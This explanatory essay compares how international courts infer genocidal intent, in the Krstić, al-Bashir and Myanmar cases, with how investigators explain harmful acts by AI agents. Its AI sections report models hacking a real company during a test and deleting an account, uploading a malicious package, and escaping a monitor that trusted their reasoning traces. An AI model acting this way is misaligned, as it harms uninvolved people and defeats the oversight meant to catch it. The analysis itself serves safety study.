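# Inferring Intent from Conduct and Speech: International Courts and AI Misalignment Investigations

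## The question of intent in courts and in AI investigations

Inferring intent means working out the purpose of a person or an organisation from what they did and said. International courts have to do this when they decide whether mass violence was genocide, because that crime depends on what the killers were trying to achieve as well as on the killing. People who investigate harmful behaviour by artificial intelligence (AI) systems have recently faced a similar problem, because they often have a full record of what the system did but still have to explain why.

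In August 2017 Myanmar's army began what it called a clearance campaign in Rakhine State, after an attack by insurgents from the Rohingya minority. Its forces killed about 10,000 Rohingya. According to ABC News's *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026), Myanmar maintained that the army was fighting the insurgents. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice rejected that defence and ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment, the six judges in the minority had no doubt that there had been serious human rights violations, but had doubts about their purpose.

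In a test of hacking skill, the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. After about 1,800 actions against the intended target had failed, the model found a real company with a nearly identical name, broke into its system, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Anthropic, the model's developer, first described this incident and two others as closer to operational failures, saying that the models had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. In September 2026, after a longer study of the same transcripts, Anthropic called the same acts misaligned and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their own statements.

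### The act and the mental element

Criminal lawyers split a crime into the act (*actus reus*), which is what the accused did, and the mental element (*mens rea*), which is the state of mind that the law requires alongside it. A soldier who shoots a farmer may have murdered him or may have mistaken him for a fighter in the dark, and a film of the shot could look the same either way.

Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (reproduced by Public.Law), gives a general definition of intent. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. So a commander who shells a hospital to destroy a gun on its roof, knowing that patients will die, intends their deaths in this sense, even if he regrets them.

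Some crimes also require specific intent (*dolus specialis*), a further purpose beyond intending the act itself. For example, an intruder who enters a house to steal is a burglar even if they leave with nothing, while someone who enters to get out of the rain is not.

Genocide has the same structure. Article II of the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) lists five acts, which become genocide when the perpetrator commits them with the intention of destroying all or part of a protected group "as such". The Convention protects groups that share a nationality, ethnicity, race or religion. The acts are:

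- killing members of the group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- deliberately imposing living conditions designed to destroy the group physically, wholly or partly;
- imposing measures to prevent births within the group;
- forcibly moving the group's children to another group.

The words "as such" mean that the perpetrator aims at the group itself, and at the victims because they belong to it. A person can be guilty of genocide without succeeding in destroying the group. Someone who kills thousands without that aim has almost certainly committed some other grave crime, but not genocide. Much of the argument is therefore about intent. In the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges wrote 62 numbered paragraphs on the acts and 96 on the intent.

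A court can find that a defendant committed the killings charged as genocide without finding that he intended to destroy a group. Goran Jelisić executed Muslim detainees at a camp in the Bosnian town of Brčko in May 1992. He called himself the "Serbian Adolf", kept telling detainees how many Muslims he had killed, and spoke of ridding the world of them. His trial judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) found that he had committed the killings and had chosen his victims because they were Muslims, but they acquitted him of genocide. They were not convinced that he had resolved to destroy a group, because he killed arbitrarily, sometimes let prisoners go after beating them, and had a disturbed personality.

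In 2001 the Appeals Chamber of the ICTY disagreed with the trial judgment about the evidence, which it thought could have supported a conviction, but it did not order a new trial. It held that a perpetrator of genocide must seek to destroy the group, in whole or in part. It also distinguished intent from motive, which is a person's reason for wanting a result. A man may take part in genocide to get his neighbour's land or to rise in his party, and the Appeals Chamber held that such a motive does not prevent him from also intending to destroy the group.

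### Direct and circumstantial evidence

Direct evidence, such as testimony from a witness who saw a shooting, establishes a fact without further inference if the court believes it. Circumstantial evidence consists of facts from which the court has to infer another fact. *Circumstantial evidence*, part of the case-law database of the IRMCT, the successor to the Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals, includes the killing of Muharem Ramadani. The trial judges had no direct evidence of how he died, but they concluded from the surrounding circumstances that police under the direction of the accused, Johan Tarčulovski, had killed him.

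Courts usually have to infer a person's state of mind. Nobody can observe an intention, so the only direct evidence of one is the person's own words, in a confession, an order or a boast, and even boasts did not persuade Jelisić's trial judges. Most cases combine direct and circumstantial evidence. The judges who tried the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić over the Srebrenica massacre of 1995 described the prosecution's case as "layer upon layer of circumstantial evidence" together with critical pieces of direct evidence, in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, a legal research service. Krstić had attended two meetings about the fate of Srebrenica's civilians, where he sat next to his superior, Ratko Mladić, and did not speak. Witnesses could testify that he was there, but the judges had to infer what he knew and wanted.

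### Which court judges whom

Nearly all the law on this subject comes from four international courts, which do not all judge the same kind of defendant. The ICTY and the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) tried individuals. According to McDermott's *The Tribunals' Fact-Finding Legacy*, the two tribunals together heard hundreds of witnesses, read millions of pages, and decided the guilt or innocence of 185 defendants. The International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court, also tries individuals.

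The International Court of Justice (ICJ) settles disputes between states and cannot prosecute anyone, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a United Nations body that collects evidence of crimes in that country. Under Article VI of the Genocide Convention, national courts or an international penal tribunal try accused persons. Under Article IX, disputes between states, including those over a state's responsibility for genocide, go to the ICJ. Article IX allowed The Gambia, a West African country with no part in the violence, to bring Myanmar before the court.

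The division between state and individual responsibility had an odd result in the Myanmar judgment. The judges repeatedly named Min Aung Hlaing, who led the military in 2017 and has since become the country's president. But they ruled on the state's culpability and left his personal guilt undecided, as AFP reported in *'Fuelling hatred'* (2026).

The ICJ has taken much of its reading of "intent to destroy" from tribunals that had to determine one accused person's state of mind. At the hearings, Myanmar's lawyers objected that the court should use those precedents with discernment and not automatically. *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (Opinio Juris, 2026) treats this objection as fundamental. Because a state has no mind, judges who ask what it intended are already applying a concept made for human beings to something else, which makes the ICJ's cases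 a closer precedent for AI than an ordinary murder trial.

### AI agents and the records they leave

The AI models in question are programs that produce text. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, first so that it predicts human writing and later so that it does well at tasks and conversations. They do not write rules for each situation, so nobody can simply look up the model's aims in the finished program.

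An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. It issues a command (a "tool call") to run code or open a web page, receives the result, and chooses the next command. Before acting, many models write text to themselves, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A transcript contains the full sequence of instructions, traces, commands and results.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or is inclined to do. Claude Opus 4.7 was taking a capture-the-flag exercise, a common type of evaluation in computer security in which the contestant must break into a practice machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the "flag". In the incidents that Anthropic studied, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, a larger body of evidence than any court has faced.

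Misalignment means that a system acts on aims or dispositions its developers or users did not want. The word covers both bad habits and hostile plans, so calling an incident misaligned does not explain it.

### What might explain a harmful act by an AI agent

The most worrying explanation is that the agent was pursuing a goal. It did the harmful thing because doing so brought about some outcome, and it would have acted differently otherwise. It matters a great deal whether the agent was pursuing its assigned task by means nobody wanted or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. In its incidents, Anthropic found that the models were trying to capture the flag, as assigned, and found no sign of goals beyond that task.

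The simplest alternative explanation is error. In another of the incidents, an internal research model tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Its training may explain the mistake. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, and the company suspects that this biases the models towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain.

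An agent can also understand the facts but misread its instructions. The Opus 4.7 case is close to this. The model wrote that the website and its users were real, but treated them as part of the exercise because the site was reachable from the exercise network and shared the fictional target's name. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope.

A model's behaviour may also come from imitating text. A model that has learned to predict human writing has learned how stories about hackers go. If its situation resembles one, it may continue the story without pursuing any outcome. A model can also continue a pattern from earlier in its own transcript, which is not quite imitation but could likewise explain behaviour without a goal. Anthropic describes a "momentum effect", in which a reminder about the permitted targets became much less effective after the model had taken a few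 more steps.

In law, a person is reckless when they do not aim at a harm but knowingly run a serious risk of it. Courts infer recklessness from conduct, and the Case Matrix Network lists ICTY decisions that inferred it from the nature of the violence, such as severe beatings. Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Unlike the legal definition, this usage does not require that the model was aware of the risk.

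These explanations overlap. Anthropic faults Opus 4.7 for its mistake about scope and also for recklessness, since the model almost never checked whether it had permission. The company also found what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. Biased reasoning looks like error, but the drive to finish the task may be causing it. Courts face the same problem, because an intention to drive people out does not in itself exclude an intention to destroy them, as Klamberg (2026) points out in *The Only Reasonable Inference*.

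### Why the explanation matters

If a court trying a charge of genocide finds that specific intent is not proved, it need not decide which of the other explanations is true. An AI investigator usually does need to decide, because each explanation calls for a different fix and leads to a different prediction of how the system will behave.

| Explanation | A repair that would fit | What to expect without it |
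| --- | --- | --- |
| Pursuit of a goal | Change the training that rewards the goal | The behaviour returns wherever it serves the goal, by a new route if the old one is closed |
| Error | Give the agent clearer facts | The behaviour stops when the facts are plain and returns in other confusing settings |
| Misread instructions | State what is permitted | The same overreach wherever instructions leave a gap |
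| Imitation of text | Change the wording or examples that set it off | The behaviour comes and goes with superficial features of the situation |
| Recklessness | Reward the agent for stopping, and block dangerous actions from outside | Trouble in unrelated tasks whenever caution would mean failure |

It is easy to pick the wrong row by assuming that Opus 4.7 needed better evidence that its target was real. Anthropic's researchers replayed the incident with an added record showing that the business was years old, and the model went after the site about as often as before. It mostly held back when they added a notice that access was not permitted.

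In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it found that more training on appropriate boundaries helped. This training included tasks that cannot be completed legitimately and that reward the model only for accepting failure. In simulated scenarios, a version of the model with more of this training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

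The diagnosis also matters for monitoring. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in that incident, because the reasoning trace led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and the activity permitted. With the traces removed, it flagged about half. A monitor that accepts an agent's account of itself without checking it will do worst when that account is wrong.

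If the model had only misunderstood one badly configured test, the behavior should have ended with that test. To see whether it would recur, Anthropic built simulated tasks in ordinary software and data engineering that the model could not finish without probing or breaking the limits of its workspace. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in about 60% of runs.

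## What intent means and how firmly it must be proved

A model that tries to cross its limits in 60% of test runs has a persistent habit. Whether the habit amounts to an aim depends on what counts as an aim and on how much proof the investigator wants, and international judges have argued over both points for decades. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, a primer on the Myanmar case, writes that the debate over genocide runs together three questions:

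- the state of mind: must the perpetrator want the group destroyed, or is it enough to know that it will be?
- the standard of proof: how sure must the judges be before they treat an allegation as established?
- the rule of inference: what may they conclude from circumstances when nobody has confessed?

A court can be strict on one of these and lenient on another. It could require only knowledge but insist on near certainty that the accused had it. A judge who signs an arrest warrant for genocide needs some reason to suspect a purpose, but can leave proof of it to the trial.

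What state of mind must be proved is easy to confuse with how firmly it must be proved. The news agency SENSE covered a dispute at the Yugoslav tribunal about joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that makes people who share a criminal plan liable for one another's crimes. It reported that one form of the doctrine carried a much lower "standard of proof" because the prosecutor had to show only that the accused was aware that genocide could follow from the plan. Awareness is a weaker state of mind than intent, but the prosecutor would still have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

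### Purpose and knowledge

Lawyers have long used "intent" for two states of mind, purpose and knowledge. A person acts with purpose when they are trying to bring about a result, and with knowledge when they are practically certain that it will follow. Greenawalt (1999), in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent*, illustrates this with an 1868 English case in which a man named Barrett blew up a wall to free two prisoners, knowing that people lived nearby. He did not want to hurt them, but the court convicted him because he foresaw that they would die or suffer serious injury. Article 30 of the Rome Statute covers both states of mind, but it applies only "unless otherwise provided", and it is an open question whether the definition of genocide provides otherwise.

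The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda held that genocide requires purpose. Ambos, a German judge and professor of criminal law, describes this as the prevailing view in the case law. The best argument for it is that purpose separates genocide from other mass killing. Its defenders say that almost any large-scale destruction would count otherwise. When the Genocide Convention was being drafted in 1948, New Zealand's delegate similarly worried that, because modern war was total, bombing might destroy whole groups and then be called genocide. Under a narrow definition, prosecutors can still charge the bomber with war crimes or crimes against humanity.

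Greenawalt proposed a knowledge-based test for people already liable for one of the listed acts, such as killing. Such a person would have genocidal intent if they acted to further a campaign against members of a protected group, knowing that the campaign's goal or obvious effect was to destroy the group in whole or in part. The campaign's victims must be chosen by their group identity, so the test would exclude most of the bombing that worried New Zealand.

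Greenawalt's best argument concerns subordinates. Adolf Eichmann organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps. Greenawalt imagines him running a camp instead, where he kills whichever prisoners arrive each day. He knows that he is helping to destroy a people, but the job requires no particular attitude towards them. Under the purpose-based view, prosecutors would have to show that he personally wanted the group destroyed. Greenawalt doubts that they could often prove this, and doubts that what the commander wanted should matter.

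Campaigns with another stated goal raise the same problem. Between 1962 and 1972, attackers killed as many as half of Paraguay's Northern Aché Indians to clear their land for development. Paraguay's defence minister admitted the attacks but denied genocidal intent, saying the aim was economic. A court could reply that destroying the Aché was the means to that end, and that people intend the means they choose. But it would then have to distinguish a plan to remove the group by killing it from a plan to clear the land with complete indifference to who died.

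The drafting history does not settle the matter. In 1948 the drafting committee adopted the words "as such" by 27 votes to 22, with two abstentions. Uruguay's delegate then pointed out that the members had voted with three different interpretations in mind, and the committee declined to set up a working group to choose among them.

Greenawalt also thought a strict definition tempts judges to be lax about evidence. When the Rwanda tribunal convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, a local mayor, in 1998, it had evidence of his public calls to exterminate the Tutsi. But the judges also called genocidal intent "difficult, even impossible, to determine" and said they could deduce it from the general context, including crimes other people had committed against the same group. If taking part in a genocidal campaign is enough to prove purpose, the purpose requirement gives the individual defendant little protection.

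Under the purpose-based view, a subordinate can still be convicted as an accomplice of the people whose purpose he served. This works well for an official who lends trucks to the killers, but badly for the camp commander, who does the killing himself. As Greenawalt observes, the commander would become an accomplice to someone else's complicity in his own acts.

*Reframing Genocide* (Mohan, 2025) proposes that courts stop looking for individual mental states and look instead for objective signs that a structure as a whole tends towards destruction. Courts would then not have to guess what anyone was thinking, but this changes the question they are deciding.

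Judges must also settle what "destroy" means. The tribunals and the ICJ read it as physical or biological destruction, so ending a people's culture is not enough. Both sides accepted this reading in the Myanmar case. Zsuzsanna Deen-Racsmány, writing for Opinio Juris, thinks the ICJ borrowed it from the tribunals too readily. Criminal courts read offences narrowly out of fairness to the accused, but the law of treaties has no such principle for disputes between states. If the ICJ had adopted a wider reading, it would have had much less need to distinguish an army that wanted to destroy a group from one that wanted to scatter it.

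### What Krstić knew

Radislav Krstić's 2004 appeal shows how much can depend on whether intent requires purpose or only knowledge. Krstić commanded the Bosnian Serb army's Drina Corps, in whose area the Srebrenica massacre took place. His trial judges convicted him of genocide and sentenced him to 46 years in prison, as SENSE reported before the appeal judgment. They reasoned that he shared the intent behind the killings once he had learned of them and become involved through the use of his corps's men and equipment.

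The ICTY Appeals Chamber thought that Krstić's presence at the meetings about Srebrenica's civilians showed, at most, that he knew of a plan to bus them out and screen the men for war criminals. He also knew that the army was detaining the men, but detention was equally consistent with screening them or exchanging them for captured Serb soldiers, which was common in that war. The prosecution's own expert had called the decision to execute the men "unfathomable in military terms", so the judges thought it unreasonable to expect Krstić to have foreseen it.

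An intercepted telephone call of 15 July 1995 was more damaging. In it, a colonel closely involved in the killings asked Krstić for men to help distribute "3,500 parcels", which the trial judges took as code for captured Muslims. Krstić said he would see what he could do. The Appeals Chamber accepted that from then on he could have known that some of the army's leaders meant to commit genocide, but held that the call could not show that he meant to commit it too.

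The defence denied at trial that this conversation took place, but admitted it on appeal. The Appeals Chamber refused to treat the lie as a sign of genocidal intent, because Krstić could have lied simply out of fear of how the call would look. In another intercept, a different colonel told someone he called "boss" that the job was done and "the grade was an A". The trial judges concluded that the boss was Krstić. The Appeals Chamber found this plausible but not the only reasonable inference, partly because the trial judges had decided that the same colonel meant another officer when he said "boss" in an earlier call.

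The Appeals Chamber held that knowledge "without more" was not enough to infer genocidal intent. According to VOA, the presiding judge, Theodor Meron, said the evidence could establish only that Krstić knew of other people's intent and did nothing to stop them from using his corps's personnel and resources. The Appeals Chamber convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide and reduced his sentence to 35 years. One judge, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, dissented because, according to IWPR, he thought Krstić had done much more than aid and abet.

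Greenawalt's test would have made the finding about knowledge far more important, since Krstić knew where the campaign was heading and let his corps contribute to it. But he would not automatically have been a principal perpetrator, because the judges would still have had to hold him liable for the killings themselves.

### How sure the judges must be

Criminal courts convict only if they are sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. This does not require absolute certainty, since a judge can ignore a doubt that has no basis in evidence or common sense. In ordinary civil cases, many national courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not.

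When one state accuses another of genocide, the ICJ requires much more than a bare probability, even though it is not a criminal court. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007, paragraph 209), it required evidence that is "fully conclusive" and said that it must be "fully convinced" that the allegations have been clearly established. *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (Adnan, 2026) describes how the parties in the Myanmar case disputed this standard. The Gambia's counsel, Philippe Sands, argued that "fully convinced" is the court's own standard, and that adopting the criminal standard would turn the court into a substitute criminal tribunal. Myanmar's lawyers replied that the two standards are comparable and that The Gambia was avoiding the criminal one because it could not meet it.

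The label given to the standard of proof seems to have made little practical difference, because both sides also accepted that the International Court of Justice could find genocidal intent only if it was the only reasonable inference from Myanmar's conduct. The court's judgment devotes one paragraph to the standard of proof and 25 to whether other inferences could explain that conduct.

Judges require less proof earlier in a case. The ICJ can order a state to take protective steps while a case is pending if the rights claimed are "plausible". According to *Genocide Without Intent* (2026), it is unclear what this test requires. The ICC has a standard of proof for each stage of a prosecution.

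| Decision | What the judges need | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICC arrest warrant (Article 58) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime | Arrest and transfer to the court |
| ICC confirmation of charges (Article 61) | Substantial grounds to believe it | A trial |
| ICC conviction (Article 66) | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Punishment |

The standard rises because mistakes come to have worse consequences and investigators have had more time. If prosecutors needed trial-level proof to get a warrant, they often couldn't arrest anyone until the investigation was complete.

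### The warrant for Omar al-Bashir

ICC judges once used the wrong standard of proof for genocidal intent. The prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, had sought the arrest of Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, over the violence in Darfur. On 4 March 2009 the pre-trial judges issued a warrant on seven counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity. A majority refused to include genocide because an intent to destroy was not the only reasonable conclusion from the prosecutor's material.

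The prosecutor appealed, arguing that a warrant required only that genocidal intent be one reasonable conclusion, and that the majority had implicitly accepted that it was. Judge Anita Ušacka had made a similar point in dissent, writing that the evidence may well allow several inferences so early in a case.

On 3 February 2010 the ICC's Appeals Chamber unanimously reversed the pre-trial judges' refusal because of "an erroneous standard of proof". It held that their test was "higher and more demanding than what is required" (quoted in Heaton, *ICC 'Paves The Way' For Genocide Charge For Bashir*, 2010). According to JURIST's *ICC orders trial chamber to reconsider al-Bashir genocide charges* (2010), the appeal judges declined to make any finding about al-Bashir's intent and sent the question back. On 12 July 2010 the pre-trial judges found reasonable grounds to believe that he had acted with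 genocidal intent and issued a second warrant, which included genocide.

The judges considered the same application both times but applied a different test the second time. When the evidence is circumstantial, proof beyond reasonable doubt requires guilt to be the only reasonable inference, because a reasonable innocent explanation leaves a reasonable doubt. At the warrant stage, the prosecutor does not have to remove every reasonable doubt, so guilt need only be one of several reasonable inferences. The second warrant therefore did not show that al-Bashir would be convicted.

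### The only reasonable inference

The test began in the criminal tribunals (Blanchard, 2026), and the ICJ later adopted it. In the 2007 case, Bosnia argued that Serb forces had committed the same abuses in so many places, above all in the detention camps, that their leaders must have directed them with the intent to destroy the Bosnian Muslims. The ICJ answered in paragraph 373 that an applicant must convincingly show intent from particular circumstances, unless it can demonstrate a general plan. The court would accept a pattern of conduct as evidence only if the pattern "could only point to the existence of such intent".

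The judges found genocidal intent at Srebrenica but nowhere else in Bosnia. They held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish that genocide, but not for committing it. The Myanmar judgment was the first in which the ICJ found that a state had itself committed genocide, according to Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026).

Taken literally, the 2007 wording would be almost impossible to satisfy, since a good lawyer can usually think of some other explanation for a pattern. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015, paragraph 148), the ICJ added a reasonableness requirement: judges may infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct if the acts in question reasonably allow no other conclusion. The court called this condition "necessary and sufficient", so an applicant who meets it needs no written plan. The ICJ said its test was in substance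 the same as the one the Yugoslav tribunal had used in the case of Zdravko Tolimir, where the judges asked what was reasonable on all the evidence taken together.

Croatia still lost. The court found that Serb forces had attacked Croat communities in a broadly similar way across several regions, but thought the evidence was consistent with an intent to displace or punish them. It also rejected Serbia's counter-claim that Croatia had committed genocide against Serbs.

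In November 2023 Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom intervened jointly in the Myanmar case. They asked the ICJ for a balanced reading that would respect the gravity of the charge without making genocide nearly impossible to prove. They argued that the "only reasonable inference" test should apply only when a court infers intent from a pattern of conduct, and not when it can establish intent in other ways, such as from the scope and severity of the violence.

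Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026) argues that the ICJ never created the problem that worried the six states. In the earlier cases, applicants used a pattern of similar attacks to show that someone was directing them. Once a court has found a common intention, it can look at scale, severity and public statements to decide what that intention was. This reading of the judgments is sensible, but the states had some reason to worry. The 2015 formulation refers to "the acts in question", and a judge who read those words narrowly could leave out a good deal of evidence.

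Another criticism is that the test favours the accused state. According to Adnan, governments can almost always offer a rival explanation, such as counter-terrorism, loss of control over troops, collateral damage or mixed motives. The result may then depend on whether the judges find that explanation "reasonable", which he regards as a value judgment as much as a finding about evidence.

Limits on the test weaken his objection. Klamberg stresses that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. A rival explanation therefore helps the accused only if it rules out an intent to destroy.

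The other limit concerns the burden of proof, which always rests on the applicant. Myanmar's lawyers were right that their client did not have to prove an innocent purpose. But as a companion article in Just Security explains, a respondent who offers no plausible alternative explanation takes a tactical risk, because the judges may find that the applicant's is the only reasonable one.

These limits help only if judges can tell an alternative explanation that the evidence supports from one that is merely convenient, and Klamberg says courts need a method for doing so. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, think the ICJ's approach in the Myanmar case now makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing.

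### Comparing explanations with numbers

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in one explanation compared with another. Its odds form is:

**P(D | E) / P(X | E) = [P(D) / P(X)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | X)]**

Here D and X are two explanations and E is a piece of evidence. P(D | E) is the probability of D once the evidence is known, and P(E | D) is the probability of finding that evidence if D is true. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. In words, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

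Suppose an army has attacked a minority and a judge is considering three explanations. The army may have wanted to destroy the group (destruction), drive it out without destroying it (expulsion), or defeat armed rebels (counter-insurgency). Klamberg's point applies here too, so a plan both to expel and to destroy counts as destruction. Otherwise the explanations would overlap. The numbers in the table are invented.

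| | Destruction | Expulsion | Counter-insurgency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance that soldiers burn only the minority's villages | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability after that evidence | 18% | 71% | 11% |
| Chance that soldiers shoot at families fleeing to the border | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Probability after both | 66% | 26% | 8% |

Multiplying each starting probability by the chance below it gives 0.08, 0.32 and 0.05. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.45, turns them back into probabilities, which form the third row. The same steps produce the last row.

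The burned villages raise the probability of destruction from 10% to 18%, but only because they make counter-insurgency much less likely. They do not help a prosecutor charging genocide show that the aim was destruction rather than expulsion. The fires have a probability of 0.8 under either aim, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and expulsion remains four times as likely as destruction. More facts of this kind, however horrifying, would not change those odds.

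The shooting does distinguish destruction from expulsion, because an army that only wants people gone has little reason to fire at those already leaving. With an invented likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of destruction, the odds move from 4 to 1 for expulsion to 2.5 to 1 for destruction.

The example also shows that evidence can be "consistent with" one explanation, a phrase judges and lawyers often use, and still favour another. Shooting at families is consistent with counter-insurgency, since frightened soldiers may take them for fighters, but in this example it is five times more probable if the aim is destruction. The Krstić appeal judges made a stronger claim when they wrote that detaining the men was "equally" consistent with screening them. They claimed that this evidence favoured neither explanation.

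### Objections to numbers

Judges in these cases do not calculate like this, for good reason. Nobody has data on how often armies shoot at refugees when they intend only expulsion. If a second judge thinks soldiers often do so to make people run faster, and changes 0.06 to 0.3, the final probabilities become 32% for destruction, 64% for expulsion and 4% for counter-insurgency. Changing one disputed guess reverses the result, and a calculation to two decimal places can hide how much depends on that guess.

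The starting probabilities are even harder to defend. A court that presumes innocence should not start with a 10% probability of guilt just because someone has brought a charge. But it cannot start at zero either, because multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero.

A judge can also easily count the same evidence more than once. In the table, burned villages are eight times more probable if the aim was destruction than if it was counter-insurgency. A judge who treated ten burned villages as ten independent facts would multiply ten eights together and get a ratio of about a billion. If the ten units that burned them were all following one order, the true ratio is much lower.

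The calculation also covers only the explanations somebody has listed. If the real cause was a local commander's feud that neither side mentioned, the percentages will still add up to 100 without it. Courts that reason in words can miss an explanation too, but asking whether any reasonable doubt remains at least encourages a judge to look for other explanations.

Some lawyers reject the idea that proof is a matter of probability. Suppose that 95 of a camp's 100 guards joined in a massacre and nobody can tell which five refused. Each guard is 95% likely to be guilty, but a court should not convict any of them on that basis, because it has no evidence of what that particular guard did. Legal rules also don't combine facts the way probability does. If a prosecutor has to prove four independent facts and each is 95% probable, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%, but a court that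 judged each fact separately might consider them all well proved.

These are strong reasons not to put a percentage in a judgment, but comparing explanations is still useful. A judge can ask whether it would be surprising for an army that only wanted people gone to shoot at them as they left, without assigning a probability such as 0.06.

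## Patterns of conduct as evidence of intent

Judges at the Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunals repeatedly had to ask whether killers would have acted the same way if they had wanted something less than to destroy a group. Over several judgments, they listed conduct that could support an inference of genocidal intent.

The ICTR set out an early list of evidence of intent in 1998, in paragraph 523 of its judgment on Akayesu, the Rwandan mayor. Its 1999 judgment on Clément Kayishema, a regional governor, and Obed Ruzindana, a businessman, has another list in paragraph 93, with more detail about methods. The ICTY Appeals Chamber gave a shorter list in 2001, in paragraph 47 of its judgment on Jelisić. The Tolimir judgment, which the ICJ later cited for its own test, uses almost the same words as Jelisić in a passage that Just Security quotes.

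| | Akayesu | Kayishema and Ruzindana | Jelisić appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Scale of the atrocities, and how general they were in a region or country | Number of victims from the group | Scale of the atrocities |
| Choice of victims | Deliberate, systematic targeting of one group while leaving out others | Attacks on the group's members or their property | Systematic targeting because of group membership |
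| Other crimes against the group | Yes, whoever committed them | Not listed | Yes |
| Method | Not listed | Weapons, extent of injuries, methodical planning, systematic killing | Repetition of destructive and discriminatory acts |
| Language | Not listed | Derogatory words about the group | Not listed |

A court may draw the inference from these facts but does not have to. The lists leave out some conduct that has mattered a great deal in other cases, such as violence without a military purpose, attacks on fleeing people, and the hiding of bodies.

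### What each kind of conduct suggests

Destroying a group takes many deaths, and a very large number of victims is hard to blame on a few soldiers acting on their own. The proportion of the group killed also matters. The Kayishema judges quoted a United Nations report that called the proportionate scale of the destruction "strong evidence" of intent, and 5,000 deaths are stronger evidence in a community of 20,000 than in one of 2 million. But long wars also kill many people, and an army may kill thousands to frighten the rest of a large population into leaving. A low death toll can also defeat a claim. When Serbia accused Croatia of genocide, the ICJ found that the proven acts were not on a scale that could point only to genocidal intent.

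If soldiers at a checkpoint separate Muslims from Serbs and shoot only the Muslims, the deaths were not the result of indiscriminate fire. But selecting victims by group is weak evidence of an aim to destroy the group, because people who persecute or expel a minority also have to pick out its members. A counter-insurgency force may also select by group if it believes the rebels recruit from one community.

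Just Security argues that using the same method in many places mainly shows that someone was coordinating the violence. If soldiers arrive with buses in ten towns on the same morning, they are clearly following a plan, but the plan may be to deport people. Units can also behave alike because they had the same training or copied one another. Judges therefore need to look at what the repeated steps led to. Repeated trips to the border suggest expulsion, while repeated trips to a gravel pit where an excavator is waiting suggest killing.

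Armies most often explain their violence as fighting rebels, and violence that serves no military purpose counts against that explanation. In Croatia's case, the ICJ considered the allegation that the attacks had caused far more death and damage than military necessity could justify. But an army that was not fighting rebels may still have been taking revenge or trying to terrify people into leaving, and Croatia could not rule out those explanations.

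Attacks on people who are fleeing suggest an intent to destroy the group rather than expel it, but they are weaker evidence if some of those fleeing are armed. About 10,000 to 15,000 people, mostly men, left Srebrenica in a column that included soldiers and had to break through Bosnian Serb lines. Almost any army would have tried to stop it. The killing of men from the column who had already surrendered is much stronger evidence of intent to destroy.

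Depriving a group of food, shelter or medicine can be one of the five genocidal acts as well as evidence of intent. The Akayesu judges gave a subsistence diet, systematic expulsion from homes and the withdrawal of essential medical services as examples. But hunger also makes people leave, so deprivation may be meant to expel a group rather than destroy it. In March 1995 Karadžić issued Directive 7, which ordered the Drina Corps to make the people of Srebrenica and the nearby enclave of Žepa feel totally insecure, with "no hope of further survival". The tribunal's judges read even this as a plan to force the population out. It helps to ask whether the victims could leave, because starving people while trapping them is hard to explain as an attempt to drive them out.

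Hiding bodies on a large scale takes machines, fuel and drivers, so it is good evidence of organisation. It also suggests that the perpetrators knew they had committed crimes. But anyone who has shot prisoners has a reason to hide the bodies, whatever the purpose of the shooting. Krstić's trial judges also linked the concealment to the group, because scattering the remains prevented families from burying their dead according to their customs. Preventing these burials adds to the harm, but it could have been a side effect of destroying evidence.

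### Srebrenica

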